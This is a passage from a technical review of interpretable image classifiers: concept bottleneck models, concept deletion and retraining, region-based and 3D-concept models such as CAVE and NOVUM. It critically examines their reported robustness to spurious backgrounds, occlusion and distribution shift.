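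The advantage should therefore shrink when there are few classes. With only two classes, waterbirds and landbirds, a concept such as "webbed feet" belongs almost entirely to one of them. The concept then appears against the same scenery as its class, so the background predicts the concept as well as it predicts the class.

### Deleting a misleading concept

When a model relies on the background through a concept in its list, such as "beach" for waterbirds, a user can see that concept and delete it. Enouen and Galhotra (2025) asked six people to do this for a post-hoc CBM and for the prototype model PIP-Net in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*.

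The experiments used two datasets, Waterbirds and MetaShift. Waterbirds contains images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and most of its training images show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. MetaShift groups natural photographs by what else appears in them. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and background that the model handles worst, such as waterbirds on land.

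| Worst-group accuracy | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Concepts deleted | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Deleted, then ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| Deleted, then retraining with CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

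Deletion alone helped PIP-Net slightly and hurt the post-hoc CBM. Enouen and Galhotra suggest the number of concepts explains the difference. PIP-Net had 100 to 200 concepts, whereas the post-hoc CBM used 10 to 30 and had relied so heavily on the background that it had learned to use little else.

Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*. They trained a concept model with a sparse linear head on five MetaShift classes: airplane, bed, car, cow and keyboard. The beds in the training photographs mostly appeared with cats, while those in the test photographs appeared with dogs. The model recognised 78% of the test beds, but none after Bénard and colleagues deleted the concept "cat" without retraining the head.

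They conclude that the linear head had relied entirely on the shortcut. That may be true, but deleting a concept can produce a score of zero even when the others are informative. Suppose the head computes

bed score = 4 × cat + 1 × pillow − 2,

and the best competing class usually scores about 0 on a photograph of a bed. A dog on a bed might get 0.7 for "cat", because the two animals look somewhat alike to CLIP, and 0.9 for "pillow". The bed score is then 2.8 + 0.9 − 2 = 1.7, and the model answers "bed". Without "cat" the score is −1.1. Even a perfect pillow score of 1 gives only −1, so the model never answers "bed" again, although the pillow might identify every bed. The constant −2 was right for a head that could count on the cat, and a new head would learn a different one.

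Bénard and colleagues also tested a head that replaces each fixed weight with a curve,

class score = f₁(c₁) + f₂(c₂) + … + fₖ(cₖ) + constant,

which they learn with decision trees. A user can still plot the contribution of every concept. With this head, accuracy on beds fell only from 87% to 82% after they deleted "cat". Over six such tests, deletion lowered average accuracy from 85.0% to 78.1% with the linear head and from 84.8% to 83.1% with the curves.

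The curves didn't make deletion safe in general. On Waterbirds, after the removal of all the background concepts, accuracy on landbirds over water rose from 58% to 98%, but accuracy on waterbirds over water fell from 89% to 36%. The model had mostly just begun to answer "landbird". (The results for the linear head are hard to interpret. The paper describes it as a trivial predictor after deletion, but the reported figures are 100% on both usual combinations and 0% on both unusual ones. A model could get those figures only by sorting the birds perfectly by background.)

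### Retraining after deletion

Ordinary retraining lets the head adjust, but the shortcut still helps it classify the training images. After users in Enouen and Galhotra's study deleted "forest" and "tree" from the landbird concepts, ordinary retraining added "bamboo" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds.

Their method, CBDebug, uses the deleted concepts to change the training data. It scores every training image for the concepts the user rejected, then gives more weight to images in which those concepts don't go with their usual class. To find the weights, it makes a second copy of the data with the class labels shuffled, which breaks any link between class and background. It trains a small classifier to estimate the probability η that a given combination of label and background scores comes from the shuffled copy. The weight of an image is

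u = η / (1 − η).

Suppose there are 50 waterbirds and 50 landbirds, and in each class 45 have the usual background and 5 have the other one. After shuffling, each of the four combinations has about 25 images. For a waterbird on water, η is 25 / (25 + 45) = 0.36 and the weight is 0.56. For a waterbird on land, η is 25 / (25 + 5) = 0.83 and the weight is 5. Each combination now has a total weight of 25, so the background no longer helps predict the class.

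If there are very few waterbirds on land, a few images get very large weights and training becomes unstable. CBDebug therefore also alters images with the usual combinations of bird and background, keeping their labels. For PIP-Net, it pastes in patches of a rejected prototype. For the post-hoc CBM, it blends in generated pictures of a rejected concept, such as bamboo.

This produced the best worst-group accuracy in three of the four tests. On Waterbirds with the post-hoc CBM, weighting alone did slightly better, at 55.6%. Both results varied by about 15 points between sessions, so the difference between them means little, but both are well above the original 25.8%.

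A language model could also replace the six users. Its deletions alone reduced the post-hoc CBM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 2.5%, but deletion followed by CBDebug raised it to 58.3%. On photographs of celebrities, the same procedure raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%.

The Enouen and Galhotra results are therefore compatible with the zero for beds. A visible list of concepts lets a person point out the shortcut, but the head usually needs retraining on data where the shortcut no longer works.

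### Shortcuts inside the concept predictor

All of this assumes that the shortcut is listed as its own concept, but it can also affect the score of a concept that looks legitimate. If the score for "duck-like body" rises whenever there is water in the picture, a user who reads the list will see no reason to delete anything.

Bénard and colleagues' Waterbirds results are good evidence of this, although they draw a more optimistic conclusion. They retrained both heads with only bird concepts, such as "hooked seabird beak", and accuracy on the unusual combinations improved.

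| Accuracy with bird concepts only, after retraining | Linear head | Head with curves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landbirds on land | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| Landbirds on water | 74.5% | 68.1% |
| Waterbirds on water | 77.3% | 82.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 35.2% | 41.3% |

The linear head still recognised 77% of waterbirds on water but only 35% on land, although Bénard and colleagues take the improvement as confirmation that bird concepts are sufficient for robust classification. The head received no background concepts, so the background must have affected it through the scores for beaks and bodies. These scores are CLIP similarities for the whole picture, and "duck-like body" very likely matches a picture of a lake better than one of a forest.

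A concept predictor trained on examples can have the same fault. *Probing the Probes* (2025) examines concept vectors learned by linear classifiers, like those in some post-hoc CBMs. It compares these vectors with a deliberately misaligned one, trained on features that occur with the concept but are not part of it. The ordinary vectors often classified the concept accurately while relying heavily on such features.

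The risk is greater when a model learns its concepts without concept labels, since only the class labels guide its training. Sinha and Zhang describe a self-explaining network trained on dashboard-camera images. Its concepts mostly described the background and missed the red lights. A training method that compares pairs of images reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) acknowledges that there is still no systematic way to check whether a concept predictor has learned the intended concept or a spurious one. A tester can paste the same bird onto several backgrounds and see whether the concept scores change, but this tests only the backgrounds the tester chose.

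Deleting a concept with such a fault would usually also discard useful information about the bird, so the concept predictor has to change. For the post-hoc CBM, Enouen and Galhotra retrained only the linear head, which left the concept scores unchanged. The new head can give less weight to scores that respond strongly to the background, but it can't correct them. For PIP-Net, they retrained the whole model, which at least allows the prototypes to change.

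### Scoring regions instead of whole images

One way to keep the background from affecting a bird's concept scores is to score the bird separately. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues, 2025) does this with a model called SEG-MIL-CBM. CLIP selects the concepts that best match the image, Grounding DINO searches for each one, and a segmentation model outlines the detected objects. The classifier then treats each outlined region as a separate image with its own concept scores.

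For every region i, a linear head computes a score sᵢ for each class from the region's concepts. A further part of the network gives the regions weights αᵢ that add up to 1 for each class, and

class score = α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + αₙsₙ.

Suppose a photograph of a duck in front of bamboo has two regions. The duck scores 2 for "waterbird" and 0 for "landbird", and the bamboo scores 0 for "waterbird" and 3 for "landbird". If each region has a weight of 0.5, "landbird" has the higher total, 1.5 to 1. If the duck has a weight of 0.8 and the bamboo 0.2 for both classes, "waterbird" has the higher total, 1.6 to 0.6. The user can see how much each region contributed and which concepts were responsible.

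Eisenberg and colleagues tested the model on Waterbirds and on Pawrious, a set of generated dog pictures. In the Pawrious training images, 90% of companion dogs are in snow and 90% of working dogs are in a jungle.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | Pawrious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 60.0% | 75.6% |
| Label-free CBM | 54.6% | 46.7% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 57.9% | 19.3% |
| SALF-CBM, which maps concepts onto the image | 65.1% | – |
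| SEG-MIL-CBM | 72.0% | 87.4% |
| GroupDRO, no concepts | 86.0% | 86.7% |
| DFR, no concepts | 92.9% | – |

The label-free and post-hoc models did worse than an ordinary network on both datasets, the reverse of the result on TravelingBirds. The tests differ in several ways. Koh and colleagues trained their concept predictor on human labels for parts of birds, while these two models score the whole image with CLIP. These datasets also have only two classes, so sharing concepts between classes helps much less. The smaller gaps may not be reliable, because the models in the table don't all have the same backbone and some figures come from other papers. The post-hoc CBM's 57.9% on Waterbirds is far above the 25.8% that Enouen and Galhotra measured with a different set-up.

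SEG-MIL-CBM had the best worst-group accuracy of the concept models. GroupDRO and DFR did much better on Waterbirds, but they offer no concepts to inspect and need background labels. GroupDRO uses these for all its training images, and DFR only for a smaller, balanced set on which it retrains the last layer. On Pawrious, SEG-MIL-CBM matched GroupDRO without training on background labels.

Eisenberg and colleagues then changed one part of the model at a time on Waterbirds to find out what the improvement depends on. These tests used a different backbone.

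| Version | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full model | 85.4% | 71.3% ± 1.3 |
| All regions weighted equally | 82.1% | 66.5% ± 0.4 |
| One region covering the whole image | 85.1% | 68.7% ± 1.1 |
| No training to match concepts to their names | 85.3% | 72.0% ± 0.6 |

Splitting the image into regions added only about 2.6 points, and it made the model worse when all the regions had equal weight. The last row is the most direct test of whether concepts make a classifier robust. The model was just as robust without the training loss that ties the scores to named concepts. The protection against misleading backgrounds comes from choosing the right regions, though the loss matters for the explanation.

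The full model still relies partly on the background. On 1,000 test images, its worst-group accuracy rose from 70.5% to 78.1% when Eisenberg and colleagues gave it only the foreground regions, and fell to 30.3% when they gave it only the background. The method also depends on the tools that find the regions. If these tools miss the bird or outline it together with the surrounding water, the background again affects the bird's concept scores. A user can at least see the faulty outline, which a single score for the whole image would not show.

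## Concepts placed on a 3D model of the object

CAVE (Concept Aware Volumes for Explanations) ties each concept to a place on a simple 3D model of the object, such as the front end of a car, whereas SEG-MIL-CBM divides a photograph into flat regions. Pham and colleagues proposed CAVE in 2025 as a classifier that is both robust and inherently interpretable. The revised version, *Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning* (Pham, Jesslen and colleagues, 2026), changed the 3D shapes, the source of the pose labels and some of the comparisons. The CAVE figures below come from the 2026 version unless dated 2025.

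CAVE builds on NOVUM, a classifier that has the 3D models but no concepts. If NOVUM is just as robust as CAVE, the concepts can't be the reason for CAVE's robustness.

### How NOVUM learns the surface of an object

*NOVUM* (Jesslen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) represents every class with a box roughly the shape of its objects. About 1,100 points cover its surface, each with its own feature vector of 128 numbers. The backbone, a ResNet-50 with extra layers that restore some of the lost resolution, turns a 640 × 800 pixel photograph into an 80 × 100 grid of feature vectors. All the vectors have length 1.

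Training requires the class label and the pose, meaning the direction from which the camera views the object. With the pose, the program can turn the box to match the photograph and work out where each visible point lands. If a point at the front left of the car box lands on a headlight, the image feature at the headlight should match that point's vector. Leaving out some constants, the loss for a visible point with vector C and image feature f is

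−log [ exp(f · C) / sum of exp(f · v) over the candidates v ].

The candidates are the point's own vector, the vectors of points farther away on the same box, a store of 2,560 background features, and the vectors of all points of other classes. The loss pulls the headlight feature towards its own point and pushes it away from the back bumper, the road and the parts of a bus. The candidates exclude close neighbours on the box, so neighbouring points can keep similar vectors. After each training step, the point's vector moves a tenth of the way towards the image feature.

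To classify a new photograph, NOVUM ignores the geometry. At each location i in the grid it looks for the best match and adds up the results:

score of a class = Σᵢ max(best match with the class's points, best match with the background store).

This does not require the object's pose. The score also does not depend on where the matches are, so rearranging the feature vectors in the grid would not change it.

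### From a thousand points to twenty concepts

A list of 1,100 matches per class is too long to read. After training, Pham and colleagues drop the points that are visible in fewer than 10% of the training images and use k-means to group each class's remaining vectors into 20 clusters. The average of each cluster is a concept h, and the class score becomes

score of a class = Σᵢ maxⱼ fᵢ · hⱼ.

CAVE doesn't require training a new head. Every class score is exactly a sum of concept matches, so CAVE is inherently interpretable in the same sense as a prototype model. Its concepts have no names, and each belongs to a single class, so a car's wheel and a bus's wheel are separate concepts.

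In an invented example, the class "car" has the concepts wheel and window, "boat" has hull and cabin, and the backbone produces only three image features. The table gives the similarities.

| Image feature | Wheel | Window | Hull | Cabin | Best for car | Best for boat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A wheel | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| A side window | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
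| Road | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | | | | | 1.9 | 1.0 |

The model predicts "car". The wheel concept contributes 1.1 to the score, including 0.2 from the road, and the window contributes 0.8. If a bush hides the wheel and is about as similar to the concepts as the road is, the car score falls to 1.2 and the boat score stays at 1.0. The model still predicts "car" because the window still contributes 0.8. This is the main reason to expect such a model to cope with occlusion, although in a real network the bush would also affect the features next to it.

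The explanation should not include the road's 0.2. NOVUM prevents this by storing background vectors. If one matches the road at 0.7, it adds 0.7 to both classes and favours neither. But Pham and colleagues' formula for CAVE omits the background.

### Tracing a concept back to pixels

To show a user where a concept is, CAVE uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from the class score and works backwards through the network, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that fed it, so that the total stays the same. Pham and colleagues found that standard LRP loses or misplaces relevance in this architecture, which has two unusual steps. One joins feature maps of different resolutions, and the other matches features to concepts. For the matching step, they divide the relevance r of a location among the entries c of its feature vector in proportion to each entry's part in the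 match:

relevance of entry c = r × f(c)h(c) / (f · h).

The list of concept contributions is part of the prediction, but the picture of where each concept lies is a post-hoc explanation, because LRP still has to propagate relevance back through the whole backbone.

### 3D consistency

Pham and colleagues use these pictures to measure whether a concept keeps to the same place on the object. For each test image, they take the concept's positive relevance, project it onto a reference mesh of the class (a surface made of many small triangles) and record the share that lands on each triangle. Then

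3D consistency = 1 − ½ × average over pairs of images of (sum of the differences between their shares).

Suppose a bicycle mesh has three pieces, the front wheel, the back wheel and the frame. A concept has shares of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) in one photograph and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) in another. The differences add up to 0.4, so the consistency is 1 − 0.4/2 = 0.8. If the concept had moved to the back wheel in the second photograph, with shares of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the consistency would be 0.3.

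This measure needs no part labels, so it doesn't penalise a concept for covering half a wheel and some of the frame. It does need a mesh and the pose of every test image, and it has some quirks:

- The formula takes no account of how far apart two triangles are. A shift to the next triangle counts as much as a shift to the other end of the car, so even a good concept may get a low score.
- Some classes are easier than others. CAVE scores 0.80 on television sets and 0.17 on boats, probably in part because people photograph televisions from the front, where the same triangles are always visible.
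- As printed, the formula scales the relevance to add up to 1 over the whole image, so a concept that lies entirely on the background would score a perfect 1. The actual calculation was presumably different. Only 13% of PIP-Net's relevance falls on the object, which should give it a score of about 0.87 or more by the printed formula, but its reported score is 0.09.
- Concepts that appear in fewer than half of a class's test images don't count. With 60–80% of the object hidden, four of the twelve classes have no CAVE concept left to score. The reported average of 0.20 leaves these classes out. Counting them as zero would lower it considerably.

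### The comparison with other concept methods

The table compares CAVE with four post-hoc methods, which extract concepts from NOVUM, and with five inherently interpretable models. Of these, PCX finds concepts in relevance maps, and MGProto is a recent prototype network. All the models have a ResNet-50 backbone. Part overlap is similar to the local coverage defined earlier, and object coverage is global coverage for the whole object. OOD-CV contains photographs of ten classes in unusual poses, shapes, contexts, textures or weather.

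| Method | Part overlap | Object coverage | 3D consistency, Pascal3D+ | 3D consistency, occluded | 3D consistency, OOD-CV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NOVUM + CRAFT | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| NOVUM + MCD | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| NOVUM + ICE | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| NOVUM + PCX | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
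| ProtoPNet | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| TesNet | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| PIP-Net | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| MGProto | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| CAVE | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

CAVE comes first in every column. The 2026 version no longer reports pureness, on which PIP-Net beat CAVE in 2025.

The lead is partly due to the relevance maps. Pham and colleagues drew the rivals' maps with the methods that came with each rival, and CAVE's with their own version of LRP. They also tried other methods on CAVE, keeping the model and its concepts the same:

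| How CAVE's maps were drawn | Part overlap | Object coverage | 3D consistency, Pascal3D+ | 3D consistency, occluded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adapted LRP | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Standard LRP | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

With standard LRP, CAVE's consistency on Pascal3D+ is about the same as that of CRAFT and ICE. Under occlusion, CAVE scores below ProtoPNet's 0.21 with every alternative attribution method that Pham and colleagues tried. Better attribution maps might also raise the other methods' scores. CAVE's relative lead is largest on OOD-CV, but Pham and colleagues did not repeat this check there.

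CAVE's concepts still sometimes mark different parts of an object in different images. One marks the front wheel of a bicycle in ordinary photographs but can jump to the back wheel when the perspective is extreme or the bicycle is bent. Another marks only the stern of some boats but both ends of others.

### Accuracy on hidden and unusual objects

In 2025, Pham and colleagues reported that CAVE correctly classified 86.6% of images in which 40–60% of the object was hidden, compared with 73.9% for the next best interpretable model. On OOD-CV, the label-free CBM scored higher than CAVE, 83.6% to 81.4%. The 2026 results look rather different from these.

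| Model | Pascal3D+ | Occluded, average of three levels | OOD-CV | ImageNet3D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label-free CBM | 98.4% | 66.4% | 73.5% | 83.3% |
| ProtoPNet | 97.4% | 60.5% | 71.2% | 74.0% |
| TesNet | 97.6% | 63.8% | 70.1% | 77.9% |
| PIP-Net | 95.7% | 68.6% | 60.0% | 51.0% |
| MGProto | 97.2% | 73.8% | 72.3% | 64.2% |
| CAVE, estimated poses | 99.0% | 76.8% | 80.3% | 84.6% |
| CAVE, true poses | 99.4% | 81.3% | 84.0% | 88.5% |

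The main version of CAVE now learns from poses that another program has estimated, and ellipsoids have replaced the boxes. Its accuracy at 40–60% occlusion is 82.8%, lower than in 2025. Averaged over the three levels of occlusion, it leads MGProto by 3 points. (The paper's text puts the lead over its competitors at around 10 points, which is right for the label-free CBM.)

CAVE now leads the label-free CBM on OOD-CV by 6.8 points because the label-free CBM's accuracy fell by 10 points. The drop probably came from a change of backbone. The label-free CBM's backbone was listed as "ResNet-50v2" in 2025, but in 2026 it was the same ResNet-50 that the other models used. If that explains the drop, the choice of backbone affected the label-free CBM's accuracy by more than CAVE's current lead.

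The averages also hide large differences between classes. With 60–80% of the object hidden, CAVE recognised 84% of sofas and 21% of buses. On OOD-CV it did worst on unusual poses, at 72.8%, which is disappointing for a method built on 3D models. NOVUM's own paper reports 88.1% on this category, but NOVUM learned from true poses and the two set-ups may differ in other ways.

### Do the concepts make it robust?

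With true poses, NOVUM scores 81.7% under occlusion and 81.3% on OOD-CV, and CAVE scores 81.3% and 84.0%. Pham and colleagues point to the gain of 2.7 points on OOD-CV. This comparison is between a NOVUM with boxes and a CAVE with ellipsoids, however, so it mixes the effect of the concepts with that of the shape. They also trained both models with each shape:

| Shape | NOVUM, 60–80% hidden | CAVE, 60–80% hidden | NOVUM, OOD-CV | CAVE, OOD-CV |
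| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Box | 59.2% | 54.7% | 81.3% | 82.2% |
| Sphere | 57.9% | 56.5% | 81.6% | 79.8% |
| Ellipsoid | 58.9% | 59.3% | 82.4% | 84.0% |
| Detailed model of the object | 58.6% | 59.0% | 83.3% | 83.5% |

The concepts give no consistent benefit. On OOD-CV, they raise the score by 1.6 points when both models use an ellipsoid, but lower it by 1.8 points with a sphere. Under heavy occlusion, they lower it by 4.5 points with a box and make almost no difference with an ellipsoid. With estimated poses, the two models also score nearly the same, at 77.3% and 77.4% under occlusion and 79.7% and 80.4% on OOD-CV.

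This is expected, because CAVE's concepts are averages of vectors that NOVUM-style training has already produced. The clustering adds no new information about the images, and the robustness was already there before the concepts were formed. CAVE does show that replacing about 1,100 vectors per class with 20 loses very little robustness if the shape is right. This is a good result for anyone who wants explanations, and better than most of the concept layers in earlier sections achieved.

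NOVUM's own robustness is harder to explain. Jesslen and colleagues compared it with an ordinary ResNet-50 and with simplified versions of itself:

| Version | Nothing hidden | 40–60% hidden | 60–80% hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 99.3% | 77.8% | 45.2% |
| One vector per class | 93.2% | 80.4% | 44.0% |
| Box, no background store | 99.3% | 85.7% | 53.0% |
| Box and background store | 99.5% | 88.3% | 59.2% |
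| Sphere and background store | 99.3% | 87.9% | 59.0% |

The shape's accuracy hardly matters, since a sphere works about as well as a box. The background store helps a lot under heavy occlusion, possibly because it stops the covering object from counting as evidence for some class.

Jesslen and colleagues interpret the poor result with one vector per class as a sign that geometry is important during training, when the network uses the 3D box to learn which features belong together. But the one-vector version was already 6 points worse with nothing hidden, and it lost slightly less than the box without a background store when half of the object was covered (12.8 points against 13.6). The one-vector version also changes both the number of vectors and the use of geometry. Separating their effects would require a version with many vectors per class and no poses.

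Jesslen and colleagues also tested NOVUM on 12 kinds of image corruption. Its average accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 78.7% for the ResNet-50 and 87.6% for a vision transformer, although the transformer did better on glass blur (78.1% to NOVUM's 65.7%). The published tests of CAVE don't include this benchmark.

### What the rivals lacked

The other interpretable models learned from class labels, and the label-free CBM also used CLIP. CAVE learned from class labels and object poses. But extra labels don't automatically help. Jesslen and colleagues trained their ordinary networks to predict pose as well as class, and these still did much worse than NOVUM. *iNeMo* (2024), which describes a related 3D classifier, reports that adding pose prediction to a conventional classifier lowered its accuracy from 91.8% to 89.9% at the highest setting. So poses seem to help only models that represent the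 object in 3D, at least for accuracy on ordinary images.

Estimating poses removes the need to label them by hand. The estimates come from Orient-Anything, a model trained to judge orientation from renderings of 3D objects, so CAVE still benefits indirectly from 3D data that competing methods did not have. On Pascal3D+, 72% of the estimated directions around the vertical axis are within 10 degrees of the true one, but on ImageNet3D, a collection with 189 usable classes, only 28% are. CAVE does about 4 points worse on ImageNet3D, OOD-CV and the occluded images with estimated poses than with true ones. Mistakes on symmetrical objects, such as confusing the two ends of a boat, do limited harm because the features still match boat concepts and the score ignores where they are.

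CAVE and NOVUM also have the advantage of larger input images. They receive 640 × 800 pixels, while the label-free CBM, ProtoPNet, TesNet and PIP-Net receive 224 × 224, about a tenth as many. Small visible parts of a mostly hidden object should be easier to recognise in a larger image. Image size could therefore account for some of the lead over the other models, though it doesn't affect the comparison between CAVE and NOVUM.

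The 2026 comparison does not include an ordinary classifier, but the 2025 version included a plain ResNet-50, which scored 78.9% at 40–60% occlusion. It scored 5 points above the best interpretable model compared with CAVE, but below both CAVE and NOVUM (88.6%). In that test, the concept and prototype models without 3D information were less robust to occlusion than a network with no concepts.

It is also unclear how far the approach extends beyond a few solid objects. The robustness tests cover at most 12 classes, such as buses, chairs and bottles, which are much easier to tell apart than bird species. On ImageNet3D, where nothing was deliberately hidden or unusual, CAVE with estimated poses beat the label-free CBM by only 1.3 points. *ImageNet3D* (2024), which introduced the dataset, also found that current 3D models have limitations as the number of categories grows. A fixed ellipsoid suits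 objects that keep their shape, and Pham and colleagues leave people and other flexible objects to future work. A bird that spreads its wings would pose the same problem.

### Attacks remain untested

Neither Pham and colleagues nor Jesslen and colleagues report an adversarial attack, and resistance to occlusion is little evidence of resistance to attack. A branch in front of a car spoils the matches at some of the 8,000 locations in the grid but leaves many others nearly untouched, and no single location can add more than 1 to a class score. An attacker who may change every pixel slightly can shift the matches at all the locations at once. If "car" leads "boat" by an average of 0.05 per location, lowering each car match by 0.03 and raising each boat match by 0.03 changes the label.

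Pham and colleagues report that CAVE separates the classes more clearly than NOVUM. This separation might make an attack harder, but that depends on how much the backbone amplifies small pixel changes, which they did not measure.

*PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026) cites two studies in which other classifiers that recognise parts first showed potential for resisting attacks, but only on small datasets that suited them. One of these classifiers, ROCK, also contains a step with no gradient, which can hinder attacks such as PGD and make a model look more robust than it is. CAVE's score is a sum of best matches, which gradients pass through easily, so a standard PGD test would be straightforward to run.
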